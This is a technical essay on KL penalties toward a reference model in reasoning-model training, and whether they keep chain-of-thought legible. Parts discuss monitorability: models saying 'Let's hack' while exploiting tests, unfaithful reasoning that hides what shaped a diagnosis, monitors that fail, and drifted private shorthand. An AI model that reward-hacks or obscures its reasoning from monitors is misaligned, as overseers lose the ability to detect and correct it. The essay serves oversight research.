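# KL penalties toward a reference model and the readability of outcome-trained reasoning

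## Outcome-trained reasoning, reference models and what counts as readable

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen copy of an earlier model. Researchers first used it on small networks that composed melodies, and it later became a routine part of training chatbots. Its newest possible use is on models that learn to reason by practising on problems with checkable answers. Training rewards these models for the answer regardless of the reasoning before it, so the reasoning could in principle stop being ordinary language. Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty prevents this, and many recipes for training reasoning models have dropped it.

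Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human writing. To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares a pretrained model with one that was trained further. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further on instructions and human preferences, answers in two sentences. Both models still predict the next token, and the later training changed only the probabilities.

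The chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before giving its final answer. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information flows upward through a fixed stack of layers for each token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it again. Long serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the text at some point, but the architecture doesn't require the text to mean what a human reader would take it to mean.

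### Training on answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known case of training on checkable answers, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The company started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. One problem in the paper is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1.

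The training software samples 16 responses to each question. A prompt template tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A simple program then compares the final answer with the stored one, here (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2. (With a = 3 this gives x = 1, and √(3 − √4) is indeed 1.) Suppose that four of the 16 responses end in the right expression, and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each response against its group:

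advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the correct responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. DeepSeek-AI also rewarded proper use of the markers, but if all 16 responses use them properly, this reward raises every score by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

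One of the four correct responses sets y = √(a + x), finds that y² − x² = x + y, concludes that y = x + 1 and solves the remaining quadratic. Another switches between English and Chinese, gets a sign wrong, makes a second mistake that happens to cancel the first, and ends with the same expression. Both get +1.73. That number applies to the whole response, so the update makes the muddled reasoning more likely along with the answer.

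The reward doesn't favour garbled text either, since responses will earn less reward if garbling derails the calculation often enough. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought under this kind of training to the model's internal activations, which training shapes only through what they contribute to a rewarded answer. They also expect pretraining to leave a strong "natural language prior", a habit of using words roughly as people do. The argument shows only that the reward puts no direct pressure on the model to write clearly, and experiments are needed to find out how far the wording changes. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and DeepSeek-AI reported that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

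An outcome reward is a score that depends only on the final result, such as a correct answer or a passed test. Process supervision instead gives feedback on the reasoning steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model and human annotators who marked the first serious mistake in each solution. Without a learned reward model, the two approaches had similar final-answer error rates, at 23.5% for training on answer correctness and 22.3% for imitating human-written solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained at least one faulty step under the best method that learned from final answers alone, without human solutions to imitate, compared with 3.8% under the best process-based method.

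Those figures come from only 200 problems per model, and the annotators disagreed enough that the 12.4% could lie anywhere between 2.1% and 22.8%. The figures also measure whether steps are correct, not whether a reader can follow them, and a wrong step in plain English is still readable. The comparison does show that final-answer accuracy is a poor guide to whether the steps are correct. One result complicates the contrast slightly. Reinforcement learning against a reward model trained only on answer labels cut the rate of faulty steps to 5.5%, because that reward model's judgements turned out to track the correctness of steps.

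### Why the working should be readable, and what readable leaves open

The most obvious use of readable reasoning is checking. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a student, who may be more confused than helped by an answer without an understandable explanation. Developers also read the chain of thought when debugging, and can notice that a model had memorised a test question, that a tool was broken, or that the model had recognised it was being evaluated. For safety, the hope is that readable reasoning will reveal misbehaviour that actions alone would not. Korbak and colleagues note that models exploiting flaws in a test have often said so outright, with phrases like "Let's hack". An automated monitor can flag such a line before the action is carried out.

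Reasoning can also be used as training data, as when DeepSeek-AI trained much smaller models on its large model's reasoning. For that purpose, the reasoning's readability to other models is what matters. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested this directly by giving two small models progressively longer openings of the chains of thought of 12 reasoning models and measuring how often the small models could then finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in usefulness to the small models.

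Whether a chain of thought is readable depends on who is reading it, and Roytburg and colleagues complain, with some justification, that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. Here legibility means how well a human or another model can follow the chain of thought as text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical measure, in which a language model grades each chain of thought from 0 (gibberish, or in a different language from the question) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Confused or mistaken reasoning can still get a 4. Completeness is graded separately, as coverage, so a full proof in a language the user doesn't read would score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

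Legibility is easy to confuse with faithfulness, which is whether the chain of thought reflects what led to the output, and with monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the chain of thought to predict or detect the model's behaviour. Text can have one of these properties and lack another.

A medical example shows that a chain of thought can be legible without being faithful. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave models hard diagnosis problems and compared how often they reached the right diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. They kept only cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without a chain of thought, which rules out the explanation that the text merely justified a conclusion already reached. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct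 responses, but the chains of thought almost never mentioned that influence. A doctor could therefore follow every sentence of such reasoning without learning that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis.

Monitorability can fail even when the monitor has all the information it needs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that analysed some C code and wrote that null characters inside a string would make the program reserve too little memory. The claim is clear but wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. A jury of three language models was given the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, and unanimously accepted the claim, but human reviewers rejected it. Over 59 held-out cases, the jury matched the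 human verdicts 42% of the time, below the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct".

A monitor can also work when the faithfulness of the reasoning is unverified. Li and colleagues had a monitor that correctly distinguished answers changed by a hint from an authority from those that were not, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that a chain of thought can be useful evidence without being a faithful explanation. If a training method promises to preserve "readable reasoning", evidence of legible text therefore supports a claim about legibility, but leaves open whether the reasoning is faithful or useful to a monitor.

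### The reference model and the KL penalty

The KL penalty measures how far the model being trained, called the policy, has drifted from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy of an earlier model, either the pretrained one or a version already tuned to follow instructions. The software runs the policy's text through both models and compares the probabilities they give to each token.

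KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) summarises the comparison. Draw tokens from the policy; for each one take the logarithm of its probability under the policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, and average the results. Suppose the whole vocabulary is two tokens, the word "so" and the meaningless string "qx". The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy has drifted to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

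KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

If the reference model gives "so" a probability of 0.9 and "qx" 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.51 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if the policy had not changed, 0.11 if the policy always wrote "so", and 2.30 if it always wrote "qx". The penalty is therefore small when the policy drops a token the reference model rarely used, and large when the policy starts using such a token often. Averaging over the reference model's tokens instead of the policy's would change the 0.51 to 0.37. Neither calculation measures clarity. Writing "qx" is penalized heavily because the reference model gave it a low probability, and the penalty would be small if the reference model often wrote "qx" itself.

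The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy's KL divergence from the reference model counts against the reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model, while setting β to zero removes the penalty. DeepSeek-AI set β to 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. After each replacement, known as a reference reset, the penalty is measured from the newer policy.

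KL penalties toward a reference model predate chatbots. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) took the idea from control theory, where KL control means pursuing a reward while staying near a prior way of acting. The researchers trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy, and then rewarded the network for following rules of composition such as staying in key and not repeating notes. When trained on reward alone, the network made choices to which the frozen copy assigned about the same probability as random picks among the 38 available actions. All three versions that were also trained to stay near the copy stayed closer to real melodies, and their share of excessively repeated notes fell from 63% to almost zero. Two of them also learned most of the other rules, but the third did worse than the original network on several, such as staying in key.

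Their other experiment, on strings of characters that encode molecules, gave an early hint of a weakness in the KL penalty. The fine-tuned model produced more valid molecules than before, but they were simpler and contained a lot of carbon, partly because the reference model already assigned carbon a high probability. A KL penalty does little to discourage a shortcut that the reference model already makes likely.

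Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, extended the penalty to pretrained language models. People picked the best of several continuations of a text, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to get higher predicted scores. The KL penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. It also kept the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores were meaningful. Without the penalty, a run that rewarded positive sentiment produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

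"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" varies β in some experiments, including those on style. The target divergence was 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. At each update, a controller raised β by up to 2% if the policy was too far from the reference model and lowered it if the policy was too close. During the project, a bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty. After training overnight, the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt. The regularisation had kept the language natural but had not affected what the model was optimised to write.

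The penalty then became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train the first generation of chat assistants. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert gives the canonical objective as the reward model's score minus a weighted KL divergence from the reference model, and notes that practitioners moved from the adaptive controller to a small fixed weight, β. The original GRPO kept the penalty, but many later recipes for reasoning models, including the GRPO variant DAPO, removed it.

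## How a KL penalty prices each token of reasoning

Write y for a complete response to a question (chain of thought and answer together), π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and R(y) for the reward. Training with a KL penalty then tries to maximise

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses that the policy itself writes. The last term, known as the reverse KL divergence, is the average of ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) over the same responses.

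As Korbak, Perez and Buckley showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why π* is best, take logarithms, which gives R(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z. Put this in place of R(y) in the objective, and the two terms containing π_ref cancel:

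J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy. The remaining divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* scores highest. This policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that depends only on the reward, and rescales them to sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

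### Two responses with the same reward

Dividing the solution for one response, a, by the solution for another, b, removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

If both responses are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, the exponential is exp(0) = 1, so the ratio of a's probability to b's is the same under the trained policy as under the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this ratio does not depend on β. As long as β stays above zero, weakening the penalty does not make a rare correct response more likely relative to a common one.

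When the penalty coefficient is exactly zero, the guarantee disappears. The objective is then the average reward alone, so a policy that writes only correct responses scores the same whether they are clear, garbled or a mixture. Lambert notes that learning from the model's own samples favours solutions close to the starting point even without a penalty, but this tendency comes from the training process and the objective doesn't enforce it.

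Suppose the reference model writes clear reasoning 999 times in 1,000 and garbled reasoning otherwise. Clear reasoning reaches the right answer 30% of the time and garbled reasoning 60% of the time. Out of 10,000 responses from the reference model, 9,990 are clear and 2,997 of those are correct, while 10 are garbled and 6 of those are correct. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy stops writing wrong responses, but the correct ones keep their relative proportions. Garbled responses then make up 6 of every 3,003, or about 1 in 500. This is about twice their original share, because garbled reasoning is correct twice as often, and more pressure from the reward can't raise it further.

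This is the best theoretical argument that even a tiny penalty keeps reasoning readable. It assumes a fixed reference model and training that reaches the optimum. The second assumption is demanding because the optimal policy selects among individual responses, dropping the 70% of clear responses that fail and keeping the 30% that work, which amounts to being able to solve the problem. For a real network, changing how often it garbles may be much easier than learning which clear argument is right.

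In the extreme case, the network can change only how often it garbles. Clear responses earn an average reward of 0.3 and garbled ones earn 0.6, so the formula applies with a reward gap of 0.3. The odds of garbling grow by a factor of exp(0.3/β). At β = 0.1 that factor is about 20, and 2% of responses are garbled. At β = 0.02 it is over 3 million, and more than 99.9% are garbled. The two styles are equally common near β = 0.043. The reference model and success rates are the same as before, so the outcome depends on whether the policy learns to reason better in clear language before it learns to garble for the higher reward.

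Rewards also have to be exactly equal, because a small β magnifies small differences. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that at β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two responses more than 10^43 times as likely as the other, if both were equally likely under the reference model. Suppose the developers deduct a little for length, and garbled responses get 0.01 more reward because they are shorter. At β = 0.001, this multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so correct garbled responses go from 1 in 500 to outnumbering clear ones by about 44 to 1. At β = 0.02, the same bonus multiplies the odds by only 1.65.

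### The charge on a single token

A language model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for each token given the text before it. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the log-ratio for the response is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens:

ln π(y)/π_ref(y) = Σ ln π(y_t | earlier text)/π_ref(y_t | earlier text)

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state the same fact in terms of averages: the divergence for a whole sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each position. One can therefore treat the penalty as a sum of smaller penalties, one for each token.

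Suppose the policy gives a strange token a probability of 0.5 where the reference model gives it 0.0001. The log-ratio is ln 5,000, or about 8.5. Each time the policy samples the token there, the penalty is 0.0085 at β = 0.001 and 0.17 at β = 0.02. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is negligible at the lower setting, but at the higher one, six such tokens are enough to cancel the reward.

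The penalty on a single token can be negative. Suppose the reference model gave the rest of its probability, 0.9999, to one ordinary token, and the policy now gives that token 0.5. The ordinary token's log-ratio is then −0.69, so writing it slightly raises the reward. The average log-ratio over the two tokens is still 3.9 nats, and this kind of average is never negative.

The reference model assigns each token a probability based on what the policy has already written, including any odd text. A sudden switch into another language may therefore incur a large penalty at the first word and a small one afterwards, since several Chinese words in the context make more Chinese likely. The penalty can also be large for a valid but unexpected step and zero for a familiar-sounding mistake.

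### Penalties in the reward and penalties in the loss

Two implementations with the same β can constrain the model to very different degrees. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm OpenAI used for its early instruction-following models, usually subtracts the per-token penalties from the reward, so they add up over the response. GRPO code commonly adds the penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as a separate term averaged over tokens. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) call these the combined and decoupled forms in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*.

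Take a response of 10,000 tokens in which 500 have the log-ratio of 8.5 and the rest match the reference model. With β = 0.001, the two forms give

sum in the reward: 500 × 8.5 × 0.001 ≈ 4.3

average in the loss: (500 × 8.5 / 10,000) × 0.001 ≈ 0.0004

The reward for a correct answer, or the advantage computed from it, is of order 1. The summed penalty is larger than the reward, and the averaged penalty is less than a thousandth of it. It is therefore hard to judge the strength of a penalty from a published value of β without knowing where the code puts the penalty and how it adds it up.

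This comparison uses values of the objective, but training follows its gradients. GRPO's averaging divides the reward term by 10,000 as well, so at a single strange token, an advantage of 1 is weighed against a penalty gradient of between 0.001 and 0.0085, depending on how the code estimates the divergence. The penalty is still weak, but not as weak as one would conclude from 0.0004. In PPO, the update compares each response's reward with a predicted reward. If every response to a question carries a penalty of about 4.3, most of it cancels, and only the differences between responses affect the policy.

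*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a paper on training without answer labels, proves that if a constant share of the reasoning tokens departs from the reference model, the summed penalty grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. The paper uses this to argue that a policy can't abandon real reasoning to make its answers agree without incurring a large penalty. The proof depends on summing the penalty over tokens. If the penalty is averaged instead, a response with 5% strange tokens receives the same penalty at 1,000 tokens as at 100,000.

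### Estimating the divergence

The software can't average over every response a policy might write, so it estimates the divergence from the tokens it has sampled. Three estimators are in common use, and their names come from a 2020 note by John Schulman. Let r be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. The table applies each estimator to the earlier example, where r is 1.8 for "so" and 0.2 for "qx" and the true divergence is 0.51.

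| Estimator | Formula | Value for "so" | Value for "qx" | Average value | Average slope if placed in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | −0.59 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 0 |
| k2 | ½(ln r)² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Training uses the estimators' slopes, which rank them differently from their values. The last column gives the slope with respect to the raw score that the network converts into the probability of "qx". The correct slope is 0.55. In the loss, k2 gets it right, k3 gets it partly right, and k1 produces no pull toward the reference model. Judged by value, k3 looks best because its average is right, it never goes negative, and in this example it varies less from token to token than k1 does. The average of k2 is wrong.

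The policy can lower its divergence by changing the log-ratios of the tokens it samples, or by sampling tokens with high log-ratios less often. Differentiating an estimate placed in the loss captures only the change in the log-ratios. For k1, the reference model's probability is a constant and drops out of the gradient, so every sampled token gets the same push regardless of how likely it is under the reference model. These pushes cancel on average because probabilities must sum to one. When Tang and Munos put k1 in the loss in a small simulation, the divergence drifted upward. Placing k1 in the reward works because the update then makes responses with high log-ratios less likely.

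In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, and with β between 0.05 and 1. Only k1 in the reward has an unbiased gradient (correct on average) for the divergence of the whole sequence, and training with it was stable. With k1 in the loss, some runs became unstable, probably because pushes that cancel on average still add noise. The stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no penalty. With k3 in the reward, training partly or wholly collapsed at every β they tried.

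Putting k3 in the loss, the combination that GRPO made popular, was stable despite its bias, but the models scored lower than with k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, the average relative gains from using k1 in the reward instead were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In both stable configurations, accuracy was higher when β was lower. Shah and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens, much shorter than the reasoning in the 10,000-token example, and did not measure legibility.

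For legibility, the more interesting difference is in how hard each version pulls on a very strange token. Liu and colleagues work out the multiplier that each implementation puts on a sampled response. For k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss it is ln(π/π_ref), which keeps growing as the reference model's probability shrinks. For k3 in the loss it is 1 − π_ref/π, which can never exceed 1. Applied to single tokens that the policy gives a probability of 0.5, the multipliers are:

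| Reference model's probability | k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 8.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.00000001 | 17.7 | 1.00 |

With k3 in the loss, the penalty corrects a token that the reference model would almost never write barely more than a merely unusual one. Garbled text consists largely of the very unlikely tokens, so k3 falls furthest short of the intended penalty where the correction matters most for readability.

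Liu and colleagues recommend k2 in the loss, and prove that its gradient equals that of k1 in the reward when the samples come from the current policy. Their proof treats the entire response as one action. Code usually applies the loss token by token, and Tang and Munos show that this omits an early token's effect on which tokens come later, even when the estimator is right. Suppose an ordinary word tends to lead into a page of private shorthand. A penalty in the reward can penalize that word for the whole page, but a token-level loss penalizes it only for its own divergence from the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that k2 also becomes biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy, as they often do in large training runs. The paper proposes k3+, which has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

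### Forward KL, reverse KL and collapse

The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's text and penalizes the policy for no longer writing things the reference model would write, whereas reverse KL averages over the policy's text and penalizes it for writing things the reference model would not. The distinction matters for k3 because, as Shah and colleagues explain, k3 in the loss has the gradient of a forward KL divergence at each token, even though its value estimates the reverse one.

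In the earlier example, the reference model gives 0.9999 to an ordinary token and 0.0001 to a strange one, and the policy gives 0.5 to each. The reverse divergence is 3.9 nats and the forward divergence is 0.69. If the strange token were a thousand times rarer under the reference model, the reverse divergence would rise to about 7.4, while the forward divergence would stay at 0.69. Forward KL reflects the halved probability of the ordinary token, but barely depends on what the policy writes the other half of the time. A forward penalty therefore helps keep old habits available but does little to prevent new, unreadable ones.

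Textbooks usually describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking", because it concentrates on a few likely outcomes, and forward KL as "mass-covering", because it spreads over all of them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame reverse KL for a common side effect of reasoning training, in which a model gets better at solving a problem in one attempt but no better, or even worse, at solving it at least once in many attempts. In their experiments on mathematics and database queries, models trained with reverse KL or with no penalty could solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Models trained with a forward KL penalty did better both with one attempt and with many.

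GX-Chen and colleagues think the direction of the KL penalty matters less than textbooks suggest. The usual intuition comes from fitting a simple curve to a distribution too complicated for it to match. A large language model is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks under either divergence, but at common settings the target often doesn't have several peaks. With a small β, any difference in reward concentrates nearly all the probability on the best-rewarded responses. With equal rewards, the responses the reference model preferred remain the most probable. In both cases the loss of variety is part of the optimal solution, so better optimisation won't prevent it. They find that a forward penalty changes the target to βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, but still leaves equally rewarded responses in the reference model's proportions.

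Li, Zhou and colleagues' experiments with a forward penalty don't settle the disagreement, because their method changed more than the penalty's direction. It applied the penalty only to questions that the starting model already answered well, and it used correct responses saved from that model. Training on those responses could account for much of the benefit.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the policy can't collapse onto a few options. This guarantee is weak because the probability can be as small as 1 in 10^43, and a response that unlikely will never appear in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts, and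 suggests dividing each outcome's reward by its probability.

When correct responses earn equal rewards, a KL penalty keeps the rare ones rare. This makes it harder to discover new kinds of solution, but it helps keep reasoning readable because it also holds garbled responses at 1 in 500 in the earlier example. To increase variety, GX-Chen and colleagues give a bonus to good responses that the reference model rarely writes, so that all good responses become equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality. However, if some of the rare correct responses are garbled, the bonus would make those more likely too.

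### Clipping and reference resets

PPO and GRPO also limit change through clipping, which is easy to mistake for the KL penalty. The current policy generates a batch of responses, and the software then updates the policy on them. During the update, it compares each token's new probability with its probability when the response was generated. Once the probability has changed by more than a set proportion, often around 20%, in the direction that the advantage favours, clipping removes the incentive to change it further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, lists clipping among the tools for limiting the size of an update.

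Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in one step, but not how far it can drift over many steps. If a strange token starts at a probability of 0.0001 and each batch raises it by 20%, it passes 0.5 after 47 batches without any step exceeding the limit. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model discourages this drift because it depends on the total change from the starting point. In this example, the penalty reflects the full log-ratio of 8.5, whether the change took 47 steps or one.

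A policy trained without a reference penalty does not necessarily keep drifting from its starting model. Lambert shows a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with β set to zero. Over about a million episodes, the reward kept climbing while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Many recent recipes limit only how far the policy moves from the recent version that sampled its training data. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models from 2026, have no KL penalty toward a reference model, but their training ignores tokens whose probabilities differ too much from those of the policy that sampled them. Lambert attributes the shift to long tasks with tools, where training fails because of that mismatch rather than distance from the starting model.

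Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference model to match the current policy. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, so the policy can move further from its original starting point without a penalty for its earlier changes. Liu and colleagues credit resets with allowing ProRL, a recipe for long training runs, to keep a KL penalty without losing performance. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes a gradual version that uses a moving average of the policy as the reference.

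The formula for the optimum shows how much a reset gives away. Suppose training reaches the optimum, resets, and reaches the new optimum. The policy has now multiplied the original probabilities by exp(R/β) twice, which is the same as multiplying once by exp(2R/β). After n such phases,

π_n(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(nR(y)/β) / Z_n

so n phases at β end where a single phase at β/n would have ended. Twenty phases at β = 0.02 are equivalent to one at 0.001. The bonus of 0.01 for shorter responses, which multiplied the odds of garbling by only 1.65 in one phase, multiplies them by 22,000 after twenty. Responses with exactly equal rewards still keep the original reference model's ratio, however many resets there are.

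That last guarantee again assumes that every phase reaches its optimum. If a reset comes while the policy is overusing garbled text, the new reference model overuses it too. For a strange token whose probability had risen from 0.0001 to 0.5, the reset cuts the penalty from 8.5 nats to zero. Going back to the original wording now incurs a penalty of about 0.69 nats at that position.

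## The case for keeping a reference model

Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of GPT-2's continuations, and described the KL penalty, which kept the text coherent, as part of the definition of the task. The case for anchoring a reasoning model divides the work in the same way: the reward checks the answer, and the reference model takes care of the language. The argument has four premises:

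1. An outcome reward is indifferent to wording. Two responses with the same answer earn the same reward, however they read.
2. Features that don't affect the reward can drift over thousands of updates, because nothing pushes them back.
3. A reference model breaks the tie. Between two equally rewarded responses, the penalty favours the one that is more probable under a model of human text.
4. The penalty needs no labels, and no judge that the policy could learn to fool.

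If all four hold, developers can keep reasoning readable for little more than the cost of running a second model.

### Testing the premises

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a formal version of the first premise. It defines language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the policy, averaged over human text, and proves that a training run whose outcome reward never falls can still end with any amount of drift. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples word for word, keeps the drift below a fixed limit. The proof only shows what is possible, since it covers every sequence of models with non-falling reward, including those no real algorithm would produce. Real rewards also depend on the language more than the premise implies, because length deductions and derailed calculations change the score.

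According to a second theorem in the paper, any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach. This seems to count against anchoring, but it doesn't show that readable reasoning makes a model less accurate. The paper defines drift as a forward KL divergence, which grows when the policy stops writing things that people write. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that always reasoned in plain English and was always right would have infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can be entirely in the answers. They reply that on problems most people get wrong, if a model gives the usual reasoning and then the right answer, its words must have changed their meaning. But a policy could also learn to write the clear, correct arguments that people rarely find.

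Evidence for the second premise comes from Sullivan and Koller, who trained small pretrained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, once with DAPO and once by imitating worked solutions. Three other small models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed its final answer. With Llama and Gemma, the guesses were less accurate for the DAPO-trained reasoning, even when the two trained versions were about equally accurate at the task. With Qwen there was almost no difference. The pretrained Qwen could already answer about 61% of the questions but often went on to generate new questions, so learning to stop made up much of its training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. That is plausible, but three models are too few to separate the effect of novelty from Qwen's other differences. Models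 trained on worked solutions are also a high standard for comparison, and the results don't show whether the reasoning became less readable than it was before training.

Drift was much larger in earlier experiments where one network wrote for another. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), one network translated French into English and a second translated that English into German, with reward only for the German. The German improved, but the English score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 27.2 to 12.4. The researchers then added the English text's log-probability under a separate language model to the reward. Together with an existing bonus for varied output, this works much like a KL penalty. The English score recovered to between 21.6 and 25.1, depending on the language model, and the German improved further.

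Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested the third premise more directly in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. A speaker network, first trained to write captions, had to describe one of two pictures so that a listener network could pick it out. The researchers then gave the speaker's messages to human listeners, who would be right half the time if they guessed.

| Speaker | Log-probability of messages under a separate language model | Human listeners' success |
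|---|---|---|
| Caption training only | −8.6 | 78% |
| Reward training, no KL penalty | −442 | 62% |
| Reward training, KL penalty | −11.8 | 69% |

Without the penalty, one message consisted mostly of the word "camping" repeated. With it, the speaker wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical but wrong about the picture. The penalty restored nearly all of the lost fluency but less than half of the lost understanding. The seven-point gain in understanding is uncertain, because it is only about two standard errors with 400 human judgements per speaker.

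Lazaridou and colleagues also found that meaning can drift even in human-written text. They trained a speaker and a listener together, and the speaker could only choose among captions written by people. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, yet the listener still picked the right one. The phrase had evidently taken on a meaning specific to the two networks. The same could happen in a reasoning model, where one network both writes the chain of thought and reads it back. A reference model can make ordinary sentences more likely, but it can't ensure that the policy uses them in their ordinary sense.

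The fourth premise is the strongest. The penalty requires no labels, and the policy has little to gain by exploiting it. A flawed reward model may keep giving higher scores to stranger text, but the average penalty is lowest when the policy matches the reference model. The remaining loophole is text that the reference model makes likely for bad reasons, such as the carbon-heavy molecules in Jaques and colleagues' experiment.

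### Pretrained or instruction-tuned

The third premise refers to "a model of human text", but developers have to choose which one. A KL penalty toward a pretrained model favours reasoning that resembles the model's whole training corpus, which mixes languages and registers and includes code, forum posts and rough notes. The penalty discourages switching languages only to the extent that switches are rare in similar contexts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose first reference was a pretrained model, mixed languages despite its penalty.

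Pretrained models also lack some behaviors that readers want. The pretrained models in Sullivan and Koller's experiment didn't stop after answering, but wrote further questions and answers until they ran out of space. Suppose a pretrained reference gives a probability of 0.001 to ending the response after the answer. A policy that has learned to stop there then incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. Multiplied by β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.007, but it still discourages the policy from stopping.

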